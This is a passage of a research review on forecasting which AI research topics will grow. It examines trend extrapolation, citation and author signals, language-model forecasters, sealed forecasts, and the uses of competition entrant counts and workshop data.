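Linear extrapolation, which extends a straight line through each topic's monthly paper counts, accounted for 15% of the variation in how much topics gained or lost (R² = 0.15). *Maximum Value Matters* reported a figure of 99% for the size of topics.

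Ajith and colleagues measured author momentum by adding up the previous papers of everyone who had written about a topic. They multiplied each total by the same constant to get a forecast. These forecasts had an R² of −0.05, slightly worse than forecasting the average change for every topic. They also tried adding up the researchers' h-indexes (a researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). That version had the highest R², but its lead of 0.02 over linear extrapolation is too small to mean much in one test on 202 topics.

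Citation momentum, which adds up the citations of a topic's papers, had the highest correlation but by far the lowest R² of the four. It best predicted which topics would gain share relative to others, but its forecasts were the wrong size. If an analyst rescaled each set of forecasts with hindsight, R² would equal the square of the correlation, which is 0.37 for citation momentum, 0.27 for linear extrapolation, 0.25 for h-indexes and 0.18 for earlier papers. A planner who only needs a ranking of topics might therefore prefer citation momentum. When Ajith and colleagues forecast the share of papers that combine two given topics, however, linear extrapolation did best on both measures.

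Author momentum is the closest of these forecasts to a participation count, because it adds up the people who work on a topic. The results are discouraging, but they don't settle whether participation counts are useful. Author momentum is calculated from posted papers, so it has no lead over them. It also misses first-time authors, who have no earlier papers or citations and add nothing to the total, while competition entries or workshop submissions might reveal an influx of newcomers. Ajith and colleagues also compared author momentum with linear extrapolation but didn't test the two together. A signal that is no better than the trend on its own can still improve a forecast that uses both.

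### Predicting new combinations

In 2021, entrants in the Science4Cast contest tried to predict which concepts AI researchers would combine next. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues describe the data and the best methods in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022). They extracted about 64,700 concepts from 143,000 papers and linked any two that appeared in the same title or abstract. Entrants received the network of links up to 2017 and had to predict which unlinked pairs would be linked by 2020, as one of them explains in *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022).

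Krenn and colleagues scored the rankings by AUC, the chance that a pair of concepts that later became linked ranks above a pair that did not. Random guessing gives 50%. Across several versions of the task, the best methods reached 93% for pairs that appeared together at least once, and more than 99% for pairs that appeared together in three or more papers. Methods that used features chosen by people, such as how many links each concept already had, beat those that learned their own features from the network.

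These percentages are much higher than the 27% precision of Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria, but they measure something else. Only 1% to 3% of the candidate pairs became linked. If 200 of 10,000 pairs become linked, a method with an AUC of 93% might identify 160 of them while wrongly flagging 980 of the other 9,800. Its precision and critical success index would both be about 14%.

Much of the success probably came because popular concepts tend to attract more links. Adding up the existing links of the two concepts in a pair, with no training, beat some of the machine-learning methods. Krenn and colleagues point out that the easiest links to predict may also be the least surprising. They also drew the concept list from papers published up to 2020, so it includes concepts that a forecaster in 2017 might never have heard of.

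A new link also does not mean a topic will grow. Predicting the fastest-growing links would be closer to forecasting trends. Krenn and colleagues mention this alternative but did not test it.

AUGUR, a method developed by Salatino and colleagues, predicts new computer-science topics from the pace of collaboration between existing ones, the signal that Salatino's thesis tested. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) reviews earlier forecasts and reports that AUGUR was tested on 1,408 topics that appeared between 2000 and 2011. Its precision reached 86% and its recall 76% in the early years of the test, but both were lower in the later years. A topic counted as having appeared once it had five papers, so the test is better evidence that forecasters can detect new topics than that they can predict a boom.

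### Language models as forecasters

Two studies from September 2026 tested whether language models can forecast research, and they reported very different scores. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) used 52 machine-learning topics and 12 monthly cutoff dates from July 2024 to June 2025. For each of the 624 combinations, a model received papers on the topic up to the cutoff and proposed five research ideas. A second model compared each idea with the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months and judged whether any matched the idea's problem, method and details.

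When GPT-4.1 was given a summary of recent papers, at least one of its five ideas had a match 76% of the time, compared with 49% when it was given up to 20 recent abstracts instead. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, reached 95% with the summary.

The small model may have won partly because its ideas were vaguer. Li and colleagues asked a model that did not know the outcomes to rate how general the ideas were on a scale from 0 to 12. With the summary, GPT-4.1's ideas averaged 3.6 and those of Qwen2.5-14B averaged 6.5. Across all the models they rated, the most general ideas found a match 41% of the time and the most specific 21%. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of the gap between the two models this explained. Matches are also hard for people to judge. In an earlier version of the study, agreement between human annotators was only slightly better than chance.

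An idea counts as correct if one matching paper appears, so the 95% also doesn't measure success at predicting growth. Many of the papers that came out within four months must have been nearly finished at the cutoff.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *BackTrend*. They took 25 AI topics that were well established by 2024, such as large language models and federated learning, and searched papers from 2019 to 2023 for lines of work that started small and later became important to those topics. Two of the researchers checked the candidates and kept 66. Each system then had to name the early precursors of a given topic without using anything published after 2023.

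The best system, DeepSeek-R1, reached an F1 score of 10.1%, and its first ten answers covered 18.5% of the precursors on the list. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Systems often named a neighbouring problem or something much too broad.

True performance could be higher than this, because the list of 66 is probably incomplete. Two annotators examined 100 answers that matched nothing on the list and judged 57% and 49% of them plausible. Performance could be lower because some models may have learned from later papers how the topics turned out. The models also had an advantage over a real forecaster, who wouldn't know which topics would become established.

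Both studies used models that are no longer the strongest available, so their scores may understate what current models can do. Ajith and colleagues also had GPT-5 write titles and abstracts for a simulated year of AI research, adding each batch to the record used to generate the next. The simulated papers were less varied than the real ones and became more and more like earlier simulated papers. A planner who relied on such a forecast might miss unexpected directions, where early warning is most useful.

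### Sealing a forecast in advance

In nearly all of these tests, researchers or their models could have known the outcome beforehand. Gracia proposes a protocol to prevent this. Before anyone can know the result, the forecaster fixes the forecast date, the pool of candidate topics, the rule for success, and the method for calculating how well a random choice from the same pool would do. The forecaster then seals a list of 20 topics by computing a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list, and recording it with a public timestamp. Gracia used the Bitcoin blockchain for the timestamp. The topics stay secret until the scoring date.

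Gracia applied the protocol to a detector of emerging topics in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. A topic counts as a "champion" if, three years after the forecast, it has at least 100 papers a year and three times as many as in the year before the forecast. It is a "failure" if its paper count falls by 30% or more.

The comparison with chance depends heavily on which pool the random picks come from. Over six past years, at 20 topics a year, 120 random picks would have found an average of 1.8 champions if drawn from all the topics in the database, and 26.7 if drawn from the detector's own shortlist. Gracia uses the second figure, because a forecaster could beat the first with a ranking that adds nothing to the shortlist.

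Gracia also tried simple methods on all the topics in the database, again with 120 picks each.

| Method | Champions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most papers in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Burst detection (looking for sudden rises in activity) | 45 | 10 |

The topics with the most papers produced no champions, which fits Klavans and colleagues' finding that size adds almost nothing to a forecast. Choosing the fastest-growing topics found 22 champions but also produced more than four times as many failures as expected by chance. If the same is true of participation counts, an analyst who ranks topics by growth in entrants will also pick many fads.

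Gracia's own detector found 85 champions with 3 failures. These results are hard to evaluate because Gracia developed the detector already knowing the outcomes for those years. Loxyn, the company that owns the detector, keeps the method secret and sells its lists, and Gracia has a financial interest in the company. To test how well a search through many methods could score by luck, Gracia shuffled the outcomes at random 20,000 times and each time chose the best of a large catalogue of methods. The highest score was 47 champions.

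A better test will come from six lists that Gracia sealed in September and October 2026. Five are due for scoring in early 2029 and one in early 2030, but only the last two lists use exactly the program that found the 85 champions. Each list would contain about 4.5 champions by chance, or about 14 if the detector matched its past rate. Gracia has committed to publishing the result even if the lists do no better than chance. Outsiders can check the timestamps, but they need Gracia's agreement to see the file that links the timestamps to the lists.

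The protocol isn't specific to biomedicine, so an analyst could seal a list of AI topics chosen from competition entries or workshop submissions. However, the rule for success would have to measure growth in a topic's share of papers, because tripling is less rare in AI. In Gracia's data, the median topic grew by only 18% in three years, and 1.7% of topics tripled. At the AI conferences, the total number of papers more than doubled in three years, and 13.5% of the topics that Khanbayov and Kurban tested tripled.

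## Do competition entries rise before a field grows?

The number of teams in a competition can jump within months, long before conferences publish what those teams learned. But in the best-documented contests, the jump usually came after researchers had a reason to be interested, and the organisers' choices caused part of it. Nobody seems to have tested whether entrant counts predict growth across many topics, including topics that stayed small. The evidence comes from a few famous contests, so entrant counts probably look like better predictors than they are.

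### What an entrant count measures

In October 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software did. By the time a team won in 2009, 41,305 teams had registered, but only 5,169 of them, or one in eight, had submitted valid predictions. Those teams made 44,014 submissions.

Registrations, teams, entries and papers therefore measure different things. Registering is usually free. ImageNet (2012), which ran a yearly image-recognition contest, required people to register before they could download its photographs, so its registrations included people who wanted the data for other purposes. The number of teams that submitted an entry better indicates how many groups were willing to work on the problem. The number of entries depends heavily on the rules. ImageNet accepted up to five entries per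 team in each task, one for each algorithm, while Kaggle, a website that hosts contests, usually lets a team submit every day. Papers are closest to what a research forecaster wants to predict, but they appear last.

People also enter for reasons unrelated to the topic. Some want the prize money. Others want Kaggle's medals and a higher ranking, and may enter whichever contest is open. Contest terms can also attract entrants. For its 2015 contest, ImageNet (2015) announced that NVIDIA and IBM would give accepted teams up to 30 days of free computing. To attract more industrial teams, it also let companies enter without revealing their methods. Either change could raise the count even if interest in image recognition stayed the same.

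### ImageNet, 2010 to 2017

The ImageNet challenge gave teams more than a million labelled photographs and asked them to write a program to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the fraction of photographs for which all five were wrong. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of entries and the winning error rate for every year. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the teams and their methods up to 2014.

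| Year | Entries | Teams | Tasks | Winning error | Use of deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 21 in 2010–2012 combined | 1 | 28% | Winner used hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 15 | | 2 | 26% | Winner used hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 29 | | 3 | 16% | Winner used a deep network, runner-up did not |
| 2013 | 81 | 24 | 3 | 12% | "Vast majority" of entries |
| 2014 | 123 | 36 | 3 | 7% | Almost all teams |
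| 2015 | 157 | – | 4 | 3.6% | Standard |
| 2016 | 172 | – | 5 | 3.0% | Standard |
| 2017 | 115 | – | 3 | 2.3% | Standard |

The breakthrough came in October 2012, when a team called SuperVision achieved an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the next team. It had trained a deep convolutional network, a neural network with many layers that learns which visual patterns matter. There had been no sign of this in the number of entries, which fell by more than half in 2011 and was still below the first year's total in 2012. An analyst who looked only at the count in early 2012 might have concluded that researchers were losing interest.

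The surge came in 2013, a year after the breakthrough, when entries almost tripled and more teams took part than in the previous three contests combined. Total entries therefore lagged behind the breakthrough, but they may still have risen before most of the deep learning papers appeared. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) found that the number of deep learning preprints had grown almost sixfold in five years, and this growth came after the surge in entries. But by the end of 2013, anyone who had read the 2012 results already had a reason to expect growth, so it's not clear that the count added any information.

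After 2014 the total number of entries became misleading. It rose by 28% in 2015 and 10% in 2016, then fell by 33% in 2017, while the organisers changed the number of tasks from three to four, then five, then back to three. If the totals cover every task, there were 41 entries per task in 2014, followed by 39, 34 and 38. This adjustment is crude because some tasks were much more popular than others (object localisation, which also requires finding where the object is, attracted only two entries in 2011). Still, it suggests that participation levelled off in 2014 and that most of the later rise and fall came from changes in the number of tasks.

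The 2017 contest had other handicaps. It came only about nine months after the previous one, according to Park and colleagues' chart. ImageNet (2017) also cancelled an extra task on pictures of warehouse bins because of data problems, and then passed the contest to Kaggle. A forecaster who took the 33% fall as a sign that deep learning was cooling would have been badly wrong.

The mix of methods seems to have been a better signal than the number of entrants, because it changed much more sharply and pointed to the right topic. In 2012 a deep network was a novelty that had just won, and by 2013 most entries used one. A count of entrants can only show interest in the task, image recognition, but the boom was in a method that researchers went on to use for speech, language and much else. Even so, the mix was not the earliest sign. SuperVision's ten-point lead was public a year before the other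 teams switched, and deep learning researchers had been holding their own workshops for years before that.

The mix can also give false alarms. Before 2012 the rising method was the Fisher vector, which summarises the small patterns in an image as one long list of numbers. A team using Fisher vectors earned an honourable mention in 2010 and won in 2011. Russakovsky and colleagues report that such methods performed strongly every year up to 2014. An analyst who backed the winning method in 2011 would have chosen Fisher vectors, but most of the field moved to deep networks within two years.

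Tracking methods also takes more work, because someone has to read each team's description and decide which methods it used. A company that chose ImageNet's "closed" option had to supply only an abstract.

### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is a more recent contest for programs that solve unfamiliar puzzles. In the original format, a program is given a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first set of puzzles in 2019. The yearly contest on Kaggle, which has a separate prize for papers, began in 2024.

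| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | Similar to 2025 | 1,455 | 8,466 |
| Entries | Similar to 2025 | 15,154 | 98,208 |
| Papers submitted | 47 | 90 | 708 |

The 2025 figures come from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). ARC Prize called that year's team and entry counts "nearly identical" to those of 2024. The 2026 figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the organisers released on 4 December. Faisal dates the earlier 90 papers to 2024, but the organisers' report shows that they are from 2025.

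The numbers of teams and entries showed no change in 2025, but the number of papers nearly doubled, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all began to report ARC scores when they released models. The entrant count could not reflect the labs' interest because Kaggle runs entries without internet access, which rules out models that a company offers only online.

Teams, entries and papers for the ARC Prize all rose sharply in 2026. There were 5.8 times as many teams as in 2025, 6.5 times as many entries and 7.9 times as many papers. After allowing for the 58% growth of the main machine-learning conferences that year, the number of papers still rose about fivefold.

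Papers rose in 2025 and the number of teams rose in 2026, the reverse of the order expected if team counts were a leading indicator. This is weak evidence, because 47 and 90 are small numbers and all the papers were written for a prize, but it is the only part of the ARC record in which one count clearly moved before another.

The organisers also changed the contest in ways that would attract more people. They added a second competition, ARC-AGI-3, in which a program must explore a game without being told its rules or goal. ARC Prize advertised $2 million in prizes for 2026, and one of its stated goals was to increase the number of researchers exploring new ideas. It paid out about half of that money. In 2025 the five highest-scoring teams had shared $50,000.

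A team that entered both competitions probably appears twice in the team count. Even if every team had entered both, there would have been 4,233 different teams, 2.9 times the 2025 figure. So the number of teams grew roughly threefold to sixfold.

Entering was probably easier as well. ARC Prize (2026), in its notes on the first of two mid-contest prizes, describes a winning entry built on an official template. The entrant had added a system for generating and choosing between several possible moves, but the best-scoring run did not use it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), a single-author paper, describes an entry in which AI coding agents wrote and tested programs to solve the puzzles. Tools like these may let one person do what used to take a team, in which case a contest could gain entrants without gaining researchers. Nobody has measured how much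 of the 2026 jump these tools explain.

The mix of methods is harder to interpret here than at ImageNet. The best entries of 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time training, which means training a model a little further on the examples in each new puzzle. Frieder's 2026 system for the games in ARC-AGI-3 did no such training. Its agents kept notes on the rules they had worked out and saved reusable scripts. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to the combination of many design choices rather than any single component. When entries combine a dozen techniques, the share of teams using any one of them is a less useful signal.

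Four teams scored above 85% on the older puzzles in 2026, which unlocked the final grand prize and ended that competition. The organisers are working on a replacement, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027. The number of entrants next year will depend on what they launch, much as ImageNet's totals depended on its tasks. If the 2026 surge was an early sign of growth in the field, papers on this kind of reasoning should gain share at conferences in 2027 and 2028.

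### Netflix and the DARPA driving challenges

The Netflix Prize and the driving challenges run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, differed in almost every way that affects the number of entrants. People could compete for the Netflix Prize with only a computer and the company's file of 100 million ratings, while the DARPA challenges required them to build a vehicle that could drive itself.

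The Netflix Prize attracted more than 20,000 registered teams in its first nine months, and research followed quickly. In December 2006 a contestant blogging as Simon Funk explained how to use matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film with a short list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating. Other teams adopted it, and it became a standard method after Koren, Bell and Volinsky, members of the winning team, described it in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). RecSys, an annual conference on recommender systems, began in 2007, though researchers would probably have started one without the prize.

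The entrants may not deserve the credit for the research. Netflix had released far more rating data than academics had ever had before, and researchers could use it whether or not they wanted the $1 million prize. Netflix then cancelled a planned sequel in 2010 after a lawsuit over its customers' privacy, so the number of entrants dropped to zero while research on recommender systems continued.

DARPA's numbers were tiny by comparison.

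| DARPA challenge | Teams that applied | Vehicles in the final | Vehicles that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, 2004 | 106 | 15 | 0 |
| Desert, 2005 | 195 | 23 | 5 |
| City streets, 2007 | 89 | 11 | 6 |

Applications nearly doubled after the first contest, even though the best vehicle had covered less than eight miles of a 142-mile course, so the count did rise before the technology worked. It then fell by more than half for the city challenge, which was harder and more expensive. An analyst who relied on the trend would have marked self-driving as a declining topic in 2007. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team had won in 2005. It also recruited others from the challenges. Much of the growth in self-driving research came in the following decade.

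Comparing the two contests by size would have been even worse. Netflix had more than 200 times as many registered teams as DARPA had applicants in its busiest year, but that ratio reflects the cost of a car far more than the future of either topic. Entrant counts can at best be compared with earlier years of the same contest, and even that can mislead when the task changes, as it did in the DARPA case. The identity of the entrants would have been a better guide than their number, since a few people from the strongest teams went on to lead the work in industry.

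### Do prizes create the growth they seem to predict?

If a topic grows after a contest, the contest may have created interest in it or reflected interest that already existed. The largest study of this problem covers awards for completed research, such as medals, rather than contests. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) examined more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each topic associated with a prize to topics without one that had been developing similarly, then compared how they developed afterwards.

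In the five to ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers than matched topics and received 33% more citations. They attracted 37% more newcomers and 47% more star scientists, and they kept 55% more of the scientists who already worked on them. Differences in funding did not explain the gap. Growth was larger when the prize was specific to one discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money.

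Matching rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that committees give prizes to topics already growing fast. It can't rule out that committees are good at spotting what will grow next. Their members read drafts, hear talks and know who is switching fields, and none of that appears in a topic's publication history. Some of the 40% may therefore come from the committees' skill at prediction.

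A contest may have a stronger effect than an award because it pays for work not yet done and often comes with data and a common way of scoring results, which later researchers can use for their own papers. ImageNet's photographs and Netflix's ratings both outlasted the prizes. But an award shows scientists that respected colleagues value a topic, while a contest on Kaggle may attract people who want a medal and leave for the next contest when it closes. The gains that Jin, Ma and Uzzi found in newcomers who join a field might not appear among such entrants.

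Better evidence comes from farm machinery contests. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas studied the annual competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939. For part of that time the society rotated its prizes among types of machine on a fixed schedule, so it could not pick technologies that were already fashionable. Prizes strongly increased the number of competitors. They also improved the quality of patents in the same period, especially under the rotation. Medals had a larger effect than money. The study supports the view that contests cause some of the activity that follows them, but it measured farm machinery patents, and AI papers may respond differently.

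A prize that causes a field to grow can still help a forecaster predict that growth, but the earliest signal is then the contest's announcement, before anyone has entered. For example, ARC Prize opened its 2026 competitions on 25 March, and entries closed on 2 November. The baseline for judging entrant counts should therefore include the announcement, the size of the prize and the recent trend in papers. An analyst could take all the competitions a conference accepted over several years and check whether those with unusually many entrants were followed by more growth than others with similar prizes.

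## Do workshops and submissions show what the main conferences will publish next?

The people who choose workshops try to pick topics that are about to matter, so a list of accepted workshops is partly a forecast by experts. Nobody seems to have measured how often these forecasts are right, or how long after a workshop the related main-conference papers usually appear. The best-known success, deep learning, took about five years to get from a side meeting at NIPS (now NeurIPS) to its breakthrough.

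### From proposal to workshop

To run a workshop, researchers submit a short proposal naming the theme, speakers and organisers, and the conference's workshop chairs choose among the proposals. The chosen organisers then call for papers and review the submissions quickly. ICML 2026 set a proposal deadline of 13 February, announced its choices on 20 March, and suggested that workshop authors submit by 24 April and hear back by 15 May. That leaves three weeks for review, compared with twenty weeks for main-conference papers at NeurIPS. Workshop papers can also be shorter; a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on machine learning for tabular data accepted one-page abstracts as well as papers of six pages or more.

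If NeurIPS keeps similar dates in 2027, authors who develop their August 2026 workshop papers for the next main conference will get decisions in late September 2027, about 15 months after the June workshop proposals and 13 months after the workshop papers. That lead is shorter if they choose another conference. ICML's workshop authors submitted only 12 days before the NeurIPS main deadline, and some of them probably sent much the same paper to both the workshop and NeurIPS.

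ICML's criteria for workshop proposals include "potential impact (promising topic)" and "novelty and originality (emerging topic)". The chairs also favour workshops in their first or second edition over long-running series. The chairs of AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, want workshops that will attract roughly 100 to 200 people, so they have to guess how popular each one will be.

ICML's chairs also consider criteria that have little to do with growth, including how polished the proposal is, whether speakers have confirmed, and how well the theme fits the conference. NeurIPS told proposers in 2025 that its chairs would decide by consensus and judgment, without adding up reviewers' scores. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a workshop was accepted because the chairs expected the topic to grow or because its organisers had planned the day well.

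### Proposals, accepted workshops and workshop papers

An analyst could count the workshop proposals on a topic, the accepted workshops, or the papers submitted to those workshops. These counts can move in different directions, mainly because the venue limits how many workshops a conference can accept.

| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | About 103 | 20 | 19% |
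| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ACL and two sister conferences, 2025 | 139 | 77 | 55% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 477 | 102 | 21% |

The number of workshops at ICLR doubled in 2025 because the chairs had more rooms in Singapore, while proposals rose by only 18%. The next year proposals rose by another 11%, but ICLR (2026) again had space for 40 workshops. Changes in the number of accepted workshops are therefore a very weak measure of interest in AI research. *CASCONet* (2017) shows a similar pattern in 25 years of data from CASCON, an older computing conference with ties to IBM. CASCON accepted a fairly steady number of main-conference papers from 1997, but held more workshops between 2000 and 2010 than before or after.

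Workshop proposals are a better measure of what researchers want to work on than accepted workshops, because room space doesn't limit how many people can submit. ACL wrote that it had to reject "many very interesting and timely workshops" in 2025, and it asked some organisers to work together. But conferences tend to publish only the total number of proposals, so outsiders can't sort the rejected ones by topic. The chairs' advice also distorts what people propose. ICML warns that a workshop on "AI Safety" would not stand out, and asks proposers to consider whether a dozen others will have almost the same theme. Researchers who follow that advice will avoid the most popular topics or give them unusual titles, so a count of titles would miss some of the demand.

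Counts of workshop papers come closest to measuring how many people are working on a topic. They are also the hardest of the three to collect, because many organisers never publish how many submissions they received.

### Deep learning before 2012

In December 2006, Corfield (2006) wrote in *Back from NIPS 2006* that neural networks had seemed outdated and that most of his colleagues used kernel methods, which compare examples by a measure of similarity. He added that a new way to train networks with many layers had recently revived interest in neural networks.

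The deep learning revival had its own meeting a year later. NIPS's *Neuro-Thursday* announced a free "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting" for the afternoon of 6 December 2007, the day before the official workshops. A blog post, *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, attributed the timing to a surplus of interesting workshops. A reader commented that the organisers had rejected the deep learning proposal, though no other source seems to confirm this. If the commenter was right, the experts choosing the workshops failed to foresee what became the most important topic of the following decade.

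Researchers seriously disagreed about whether to move beyond convex models. A convex model has a single best solution that a training algorithm can reliably find, but deep networks offer no such guarantee. In a talk the next day, LeCun (2007) complained that machine-learning theory had "essentially never moved beyond convex models". He reported that the satellite meeting had concluded that complex tasks would need non-convex models anyway. A selection committee that shared the majority's preference for convex models could easily have seen deep learning as a step backwards.

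The topic then got official workshops. ICML (2009) hosted one on learning feature hierarchies, with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun among its five organisers. An attendee's notes, *NIPS 2010* (2010), describe a deep learning workshop whose panel included all three and Jitendra Malik, who also spoke about visual recognition. NIPS hosted another in 2011.

Nobody seems to have published attendance or submission figures for any of these meetings, so we can't tell whether participation was rising. The only evidence of growth is the list of names, and much of it repeats the same few people each year. Malik's presence may have been a more useful sign, since he came from computer vision, where deep learning had its breakthrough two years later.

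The workshops also emphasized the wrong part of the topic. *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Bengio, Coates and colleagues, 2011), which introduced that year's workshop, stressed algorithms that learn from unlabelled data, but the network that won the ImageNet contest in October 2012 learned from labelled photographs. By 2013 the workshop that Bengio, Larochelle and colleagues ran at NIPS was called *Deep Learning*.

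A five-year lead time is longer than the three to four years at which Klavans and colleagues thought forecasts from papers worked best. A forecaster who had flagged deep learning in December 2007 and checked the prediction three years later would probably have counted it as a false alarm.

### Workshops that led nowhere

A fair judgment also needs a list of the workshops that never led to a boom, which nobody appears to have compiled. A workshop at NIPS 2007 shows why this would be difficult. In *Principles of Learning Problem Design*, Langford and Beygelzimer proposed a full-day workshop on an area they called "new and not entirely defined", and the committee accepted it. The name does not seem to have caught on. But one of their examples was turning problems without labels into problems with labels, which is close to what researchers now call self-supervised learning, a keyword that authors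 gave to 473 ICLR submissions between 2017 and 2024. Whether an analyst counts the workshop as a success therefore depends on whether they track its name or that idea.

Starting outside the official programme doesn't make a workshop a better predictor of what the main conference will publish. According to *NIPS outcome and MLOSS Workshop* (2008), a workshop on open-source software for machine learning was left out of the 2005 NIPS programme, ran as a satellite meeting, and got an official place a year later. Open-source software became essential to the field, but mostly as a tool for researchers rather than a topic of their papers.

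A more recent list would be easier to score. In 2022 the NeurIPS programme included a workshop on higher-order optimisation, which trains networks using the curvature of the error as well as its slope. Its organisers wanted these methods to become mainstream. The programme also included the first workshop on tabular data and the third on offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded experience. An analyst could take every workshop from that year, count the papers on its theme in 2022 and 2025, and see how many of these counts tripled.

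A test of whether workshop themes predict growth would need a baseline. Of the topics that Khanbayov and Kurban tested, 13.5% tripled in three years. If workshop themes tripled at the same rate, about 14 of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS accepted in 2026 would have themes that triple by 2029, and the chairs' choices would predict growth no better than a random draw of topics.

### AUGUR and the pace of collaboration

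The closest thing to a study of the lag is AUGUR, a forecaster that uses the pace of collaboration between fields instead of workshop counts. Salatino, Osborne and Motta (2018) built it from three million computer-science papers.

AUGUR begins with pairs of topics. For each year, it calculates how strongly two topics are connected:

Strength = harmonic mean of (joint papers / papers on topic A) and (joint papers / papers on topic B)

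Suppose topic A has 200 papers, topic B has 50, and 10 papers cover both. The shared papers make up 0.05 of topic A and 0.20 of topic B, and the strength of collaboration is the harmonic mean of these fractions, 0.08. The pace of collaboration is the slope of the straight line that best fits the strength over five years. If the strength went from 0 to 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the pace would be 0.02 a year.

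The program then looks for triangles, meaning three topics all linked to one another, and averages the pace along the three sides with another harmonic mean. It discards the slow triangles, finds those that are faster than their neighbours, and groups the topics around them into a cluster. Each cluster is a forecast that a new topic will soon emerge from those "ancestor" topics.

Salatino and colleagues compared each year's clusters with the topics that appeared in the following two years. They gave each new topic 25 ancestors, the ones most closely tied to it in its first five years. A cluster counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the ancestors of at least one new topic. Precision is the fraction of clusters that matched a new topic, and recall is the fraction of new topics that matched a cluster.

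| Forecast year | New topics in the next two years | Precision | Recall | Precision, stricter match | Recall, stricter match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 343 | 86% | 76% | 64% | 41% |
| 2003 | 378 | 83% | 79% | 70% | 51% |
| 2005 | 194 | 71% | 66% | 56% | 43% |
| 2007 | 39 | 28% | 44% | 15% | 28% |
| 2009 | 17 | 9% | 76% | 3% | 24% |

The decline after 2005 probably comes from a fault in the data. The number of new topics fell from 241 in 2005 to five in 2011, and Salatino and colleagues suspect that papers were missing from their collection. With so few new topics to match, most clusters were bound to look like false alarms. They do not trust the results for the years after 2006.

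The early scores are probably generous. The looser match required the two lists to share at least a tenth of all the topics on either, so a cluster of 20 topics and a list of 25 ancestors needed only five in common. Salatino and colleagues also added broader fields to both lists, so that two lists could match on a parent field. For forecasts made in 2000, this raised precision from 62% to 78% and recall from 39% to 70%. The four other clustering methods they tried mostly scored close to zero, but they were easy to beat because they often grouped hundreds of topics together.

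AUGUR's success makes it plausible that workshops could help, because organisers often use them to bring fields together. The organisers of the 2022 workshop on table data wanted to connect machine learning, language processing and data management, three topics that could form one of AUGUR's triangles. AUGUR could detect the connection only after researchers in those fields published joint papers, whereas the call for papers named all three fields before the meeting. Nobody seems to have fed workshop calls into such a system. Salatino and colleagues describe a related method by Furukawa and colleagues, who linked conferences by the keywords of their papers and treated growing similarity between conferences as a sign of an emerging topic.

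### A test with ICLR submissions

ICLR makes every submission public, including those it rejects, so analysts can test directly whether submissions show what the conference will publish next. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, collected 24,445 submissions from 2017 to 2024 and used authors' keywords to assign 53.4% of them to 45 topics. Over that period, generative adversarial networks, recurrent networks (an older design for text and other sequences) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a network) lost popularity, while diffusion models gained it.

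Acceptance rates at ICLR showed no systematic difference between topics. A topic's share of submissions is therefore roughly its share of accepted papers some months later, so submissions give hardly any advance notice of the conference programme. They are more useful as the outcome to predict from workshops.

An analyst could run the test in four steps:

1. For each forecast year, build the topic list only from keywords that authors had used by then. The existing 45 topics draw on all eight years, so they include large language models, which few forecasters would have listed in 2017.
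2. Assign the workshops that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had announced by that date to the topics, using titles and calls for papers.
3. Forecast each topic's share of the next year's submissions from its past trend. Then repeat the forecast with the workshops added, and with workshop papers where organisers have published them.
4. Fit both methods on submissions up to 2021, and score them on 2022 to 2024.

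The analyst should also match authors and titles across workshops and conferences. A group may send a paper to an ICML workshop in April and an improved version to ICLR in the autumn. The workshop count would then seem to predict interest in the topic, when both counts include the same work.

With 45 topics and three scored years, the test would have only 135 forecasts, and if one topic in ten booms, only 13 or 14 of them would involve a boom. A modest improvement from using workshop data would be hard to tell from luck, so adding the submissions for 2025 and 2026 would help.

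### Why submission counts are inflated

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Behind the Paper Explosion* that ICLR received 23.9 times as many submissions in 2025 as in 2017, from 25.0 times as many authors. When they divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, the average author's output fell by 4.5%. The average author was named on 37% more papers, but the average team grew by 44%.

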